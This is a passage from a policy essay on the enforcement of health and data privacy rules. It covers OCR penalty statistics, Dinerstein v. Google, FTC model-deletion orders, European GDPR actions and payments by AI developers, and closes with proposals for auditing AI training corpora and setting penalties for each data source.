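| Gave technical assistance without investigating | 9,392 | 33% |
| Investigated and found too little evidence of a violation | 704 | 2% |
| Investigated and obtained corrective action or gave assistance | 666 | 2% |

Nine of the 28,228 complaints ended in a payment, or about one in 3,100. Of the 1,370 complaints that OCR investigated, one in 152 did. Reviews that began in other ways, mostly with breach reports, led to payment more often, in 13 of 797 cases (one in 61). The 22 payments totaled $9,944,612.

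These odds do not apply to a patient with strong evidence against a hospital, because many complaints concern organizations or conduct that HIPAA does not cover. Of the nine cases, six concerned patients who could not get their own records, and two concerned poor security. In the ninth, a woman asked Holy Redeemer Hospital in Pennsylvania to send one test result to a prospective employer. The hospital sent her whole record, including her gynecological and obstetric history, and later paid $35,581 over the disclosure.

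### What the payments are for

Fifteen of the 22 cases in 2024 concerned security, and they brought in 93% of the money. Typically a hacker got in, and OCR then found that the organization had never done a proper risk analysis, the assessment of threats to electronic records that HIPAA requires.

The HIPAA Journal counts 21 penalties announced in 2025, and most of those it lists involve a missing or inadequate risk analysis. OCR has announced at least ten more in 2026, nine of them after a hack or a phishing email, including the small MMG Fusion settlement. In April, HHS announced four ransomware settlements totaling $1,165,000, and OCR had found no adequate risk analysis in any of the four cases. A June settlement with the health plan of the retailer Spencer Gifts was OCR's 20th ransomware case, according to HHS (2026). Jaeger (2026), in *OSF Healthcare pays $552,250 for HIPAA violations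 from ransomware breach*, reports another in August.

The tenth case concerned Azul Vision, which took two years to give a patient a copy of her records and paid $50,000. It was OCR's 55th case in a campaign, begun in 2019, to enforce patients' right to obtain their records (Fisher, 2026, *Record Access Remains an Issue*). Providers have had 30 days to answer such requests, with one 30-day extension. A final rule issued in November shortens the deadline to 15 days, according to Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*.

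Hacking cases dominate enforcement partly because hacking accounts for most of the large breaches reported. *HIPAA Enforcement & Breach Trends Through Mid-2026* (2026), by Medcurity, a company that sells compliance software, counts 246 hacking incidents among the 283 large breaches reported from January to early June. A hospital notices ransomware because its computers stop working, but nothing similar alerts it when its own managers approve an improper use of patient data.

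The HIPAA Journal's list of penalties from 2008 to April 2026 includes none attributed to failed de-identification or unauthorized model training. Some older entries are labeled only "Multiple HIPAA Violations", so the list doesn't completely rule out such a case, but OCR has evidently never used a penalty for either violation to warn others.

The closest cases involve other kinds of unauthorized use. An Alabama dentist running for the state senate gave patients' information to his campaign manager and a marketing company. Hall Render's *Impermissible Disclosures of PHI Leads to Settlement for Dental Practice* (2022) reports that his practice paid $62,500. NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital paid $2.2 million in 2016 for letting a television crew film patients without authorization, and three Boston hospitals paid a combined $999,000 in 2018 for similar filming. Outsiders could see these violations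 because patients got campaign letters or appeared on television, but a patient would see no sign that their chart had gone into a training set.

### Dinerstein v. Google

A patient who does discover such a use can seldom sue over it. The patient must find a law other than HIPAA to sue under and, in federal court, must also have standing. Standing requires a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen, and that the defendant caused.

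Matt Dinerstein, a former patient at the University of Chicago's hospital, failed that test. In 2017 the university and its medical center began working with Google on models to predict hospital readmissions and other medical events. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2020), the university gave Google the "de-identified" records of all adult patients treated at its hospital over several years. Dinerstein sued the university and Google in 2019, arguing that the records still contained dates of treatment and free-text notes, and that Google could combine them with its data on people's movements to identify patients.

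The trial judge dismissed the case in 2020 because Dinerstein had not stated a valid legal claim. In July 2023 the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal on a different ground. According to Midpage's *Matt Dinerstein v. Google LLC*, the court ruled that Dinerstein had not plausibly alleged a concrete injury. He did not claim that Google had identified him or tried to, and Google's agreement with the university prohibited it from doing so.

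The court's view was reasonable, since a risk that never materializes may harm nobody. But patients have no way to show harm under this rule, because only Google could know whether it had matched a record to a name. Federal standing rules do not bind state courts, so another patient could try suing in one. The trial judge, however, doubted that Illinois recognized one of Dinerstein's main claims, a new kind of suit for breach of medical confidentiality.

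Patients receive much more compensation when thieves publish their data. In 2023, hackers posted clinical photographs of patients of Lehigh Valley Health Network in Pennsylvania after it did not pay a ransom. The patients settled a class action for $65 million in 2024. Fisher (2026) reports in *Ransomware Fallout* that OCR settled over the same attack this October for $800,000. Hughes (2026) reports in *DaVita agrees to pay $15M to settle claims from data breach* that DaVita, a dialysis company, has agreed to pay $15 million over a breach that affected 2.7 million people. That is less than $6 each before lawyers' fees.

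If the hospital sells the bus driver's de-identified chart to an AI developer, the sale will not appear in her accounting of disclosures. If she finds out anyway and complains, OCR will probably close the complaint because properly de-identified data are not PHI. If she sues, a federal court will ask what injury she has suffered. If a hacker steals the chart with her name on it, the hospital must notify her by letter, OCR will review the breach, and she may receive some money.

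### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers many companies that HIPAA does not, because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in general. In 2023 it brought its first case under its health breach rule, against GoodRx, a drug discount service that had told Facebook and Google which medicines its users were looking up. GoodRx paid $1.5 million. BetterHelp, an online therapy company, agreed to pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' details with advertisers after promising to keep them private.

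The FTC has also ordered companies to delete models, a remedy OCR has not used. In 2021, the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app that had trained face recognition software on users' pictures after misleading them about the feature. Everalbum had to delete the models it had built with users' pictures, along with the pictures of users who had closed their accounts. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms it had built from data that its weight-loss app collected from children without parental permission.

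Deleting a model avoids the unsolved problem of making it forget particular training data. Deletion can also cost the developer far more than a fine, because the developer loses both the computing time spent on training and the product. However, the FTC has obtained deletion orders only in settlements over much smaller systems that the companies still controlled. The developer of an open-weight model does not control the copies that others have downloaded.

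State attorneys general can enforce HIPAA, but they often prefer their own consumer and privacy laws, under which cases tend to be easier to win. They have sometimes collected more than OCR for the same breach. Anthem, an insurer, paid OCR $16 million, the largest HIPAA settlement to date, and paid a group of states $48.2 million. Comstar, an ambulance billing company, paid OCR $75,000 and two states $515,000. However, some headline amounts overstate what a company pays. Perry Johnson, the vendor that settled with several states for up to $10 million, will pay $300,000 now and the rest only if it fails to improve its security (Smalley, 2026, *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack*).

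States have also penalized data sharing that did not involve hacking. New York fined NewYork-Presbyterian $300,000 in 2023 because tracking tools on its website had passed patients' information to other companies. That violation is closer to unlawful reuse of data than almost any case on OCR's list.

### European regulators

Under the GDPR, European data protection authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and can order it to stop using the data. They do not have to wait for a breach or prove that anyone was injured.

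Regulators' orders have sometimes had more effect than their fines. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, until OpenAI gave people more information and a way to object to training. In 2024 Ireland's regulator took X to court over its use of public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X paid nothing but agreed not to use the posts it had collected from European users between May 7 and August 1 of that year.

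Collecting fines has proved harder. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have together fined Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photos of faces from the web, more than €90 million. Clearview has no European office, denies that the GDPR applies to it, and has apparently paid little or none of the money. A UK tribunal overturned a separate £7.5 million fine against the company in 2023, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in 2025 and sent the case back.

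### What AI developers have paid

The penalties directly concerning training data vary enormously:

| Company | Complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Downloaded pirated books | $1.5 billion settlement with authors, 2025 |
| Google | Used news articles for its Bard chatbot without telling publishers, among other broken commitments | €250 million fine from France's competition authority, 2024 |
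| OpenAI | Trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, among other failings | €15 million fine from Italy's data protection authority, 2024, which a Rome court reportedly annulled in March 2026 |
| WW International | Collected children's data without parents' permission | $1.5 million and deletion of algorithms, 2022 |
| Scatter Lab (South Korea) | Trained a chatbot on about 600,000 people's private messages | Fine of 103 million won (about $93,000), 2021 |

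Scatter Lab did what most worries users of AI products, and its fine came to about 15 cents per person. Anthropic's payment comes to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Copyright law largely explains the difference. An American author who registered a book in time can claim at least $750 for its infringement, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, without proving financial loss. At those rates, claims for 480,000 books could have totaled between $360 million and $72 billion. Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR sets a minimum payment per person.

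However, the size of the settlement can mislead, because Anthropic was paying for how it got the copies, not for training on books, which Judge Alsup had already ruled was fair use. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not its models. It also wouldn't help the woman who posted about her seizure, since hardly anyone registers the copyright in a forum post.

The case also shows how violations come to light when plaintiffs can sue. The authors' lawyers obtained internal documents and testimony showing that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. This had not appeared in any published summary of its training data.

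### Weak deterrence or wide compliance

OCR's record could mean that most health organizations follow the rules. About half of the complaint investigations it completed in 2024 found too little evidence of a violation. When OCR did find a problem, it usually got it fixed, with corrective action in 663 complaint cases and 670 reviews. The yearly Veterans Affairs audits found that researchers rarely failed to get a required authorization. Fines are also only part of what a violation costs, as Lehigh Valley's patients showed.

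Organizations may instead break the rules because they expect to get away with it. OCR last audited a broad sample of organizations in 2016 and 2017, and found that only 14% of covered entities and 17% of business associates were substantially meeting the risk analysis requirement, which had been in force for over a decade. The same failure still turns up in nearly every hacking settlement. OCR also faces legal limits. According to Mondaq, a federal appeals court in 2021 threw out as arbitrary and capricious OCR's $4.3 million penalty against MD Anderson Cancer Center, which had lost unencrypted devices holding patient data.

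Both readings may be partly right. The evidence for compliance comes from consent forms that somebody inspects every year, and the evidence against it comes from a security duty that OCR rarely checks until after a breach. The record doesn't show which reading is right for reuse without permission, because OCR hears only about violations that somebody noticed and reported. A year without a de-identification case could mean that hospitals de-identify properly or that nobody looked. Random audits would show which explanation is right, but OCR has no money for them.

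### What a regulator would have to see

A regulator of training corpora would learn of even fewer violations if it relied on complaints, because few people know their words are in a corpus. A lookup service would help some people find out and complain. To detect other violations, the regulator would have to inspect the developer's logs of addresses, dates and terms itself.

A regulator can often detect violations in a very large corpus by checking a small random sample. Suppose 2% of a developer's documents came from sites that had refused AI training. If the regulator drew 150 documents at random and compared each with the register of refusals, it would find at least one violation about 95% of the time, because the chance that the sample contains none is 0.98^150, or about 5%. These odds are about the same whether the corpus has a million documents or ten billion. A violation that affects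 one page in a million would almost certainly escape such a sample, so the regulator should also inspect selected sources, such as patient forums.

The developer might also falsify the log or omit entries. The regulator could therefore search the corpus itself for passages it had planted on pages that refuse crawlers. It would also need to protect, and perhaps reward, employees who report violations. UK Biobank learned of the Xianyu listings only from an anonymous email.

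HIPAA's duty to report breaches would be worth copying, but a developer would have to report when it discovers that it trained on text covered by a refusal, or that its model reproduces private passages. The penalty for concealing a violation would have to be larger than the penalty for reporting it. The fine for a missing log would likewise have to be at least as large as the fine for the worst violation the log could have revealed. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to discard the log.

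Detecting and penalizing violations requires a budget. OCR has broad legal powers, but it depends on Congress for the funds to use them. An annual fee on large developers could pay for audits, with the amount set in law so that the regulator does not depend on the goodwill of the companies it inspects.

### Penalties for each source

For public web pages, the regulator should check the log against the register and punish repeated failures. A single missed page should lead to a correction, as a single lapse usually does at OCR. A developer that systematically ignores refusals should face a minimum payment per page because almost nobody could prove a financial loss, which is also why copyright law has a minimum. The developer should also have to remove the pages before its next training run.

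The owner of a licensed archive can sue for breach of contract and has enough money at stake to do so. The people described in the archive cannot sue under that contract, so the regulator should be able to enforce the clauses that protect them.

Conversations are the easiest source to audit. The company knows which users refused, and an auditor can compare their settings with the list of accounts in the training set. Under a rule like Dinerstein's, a user whose chats went into training against her settings might still have trouble showing an injury, so a statute should give her a fixed sum without requiring proof of injury.

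Paid contributors can enforce their own contracts, but few will find that worthwhile when the fee was small, so a regulator could act for them as a group. Orders to delete models make the most sense for brokered data, because a developer that buys records without evidence of permission has made a deliberate choice and would treat a modest fine as part of the price of the data.
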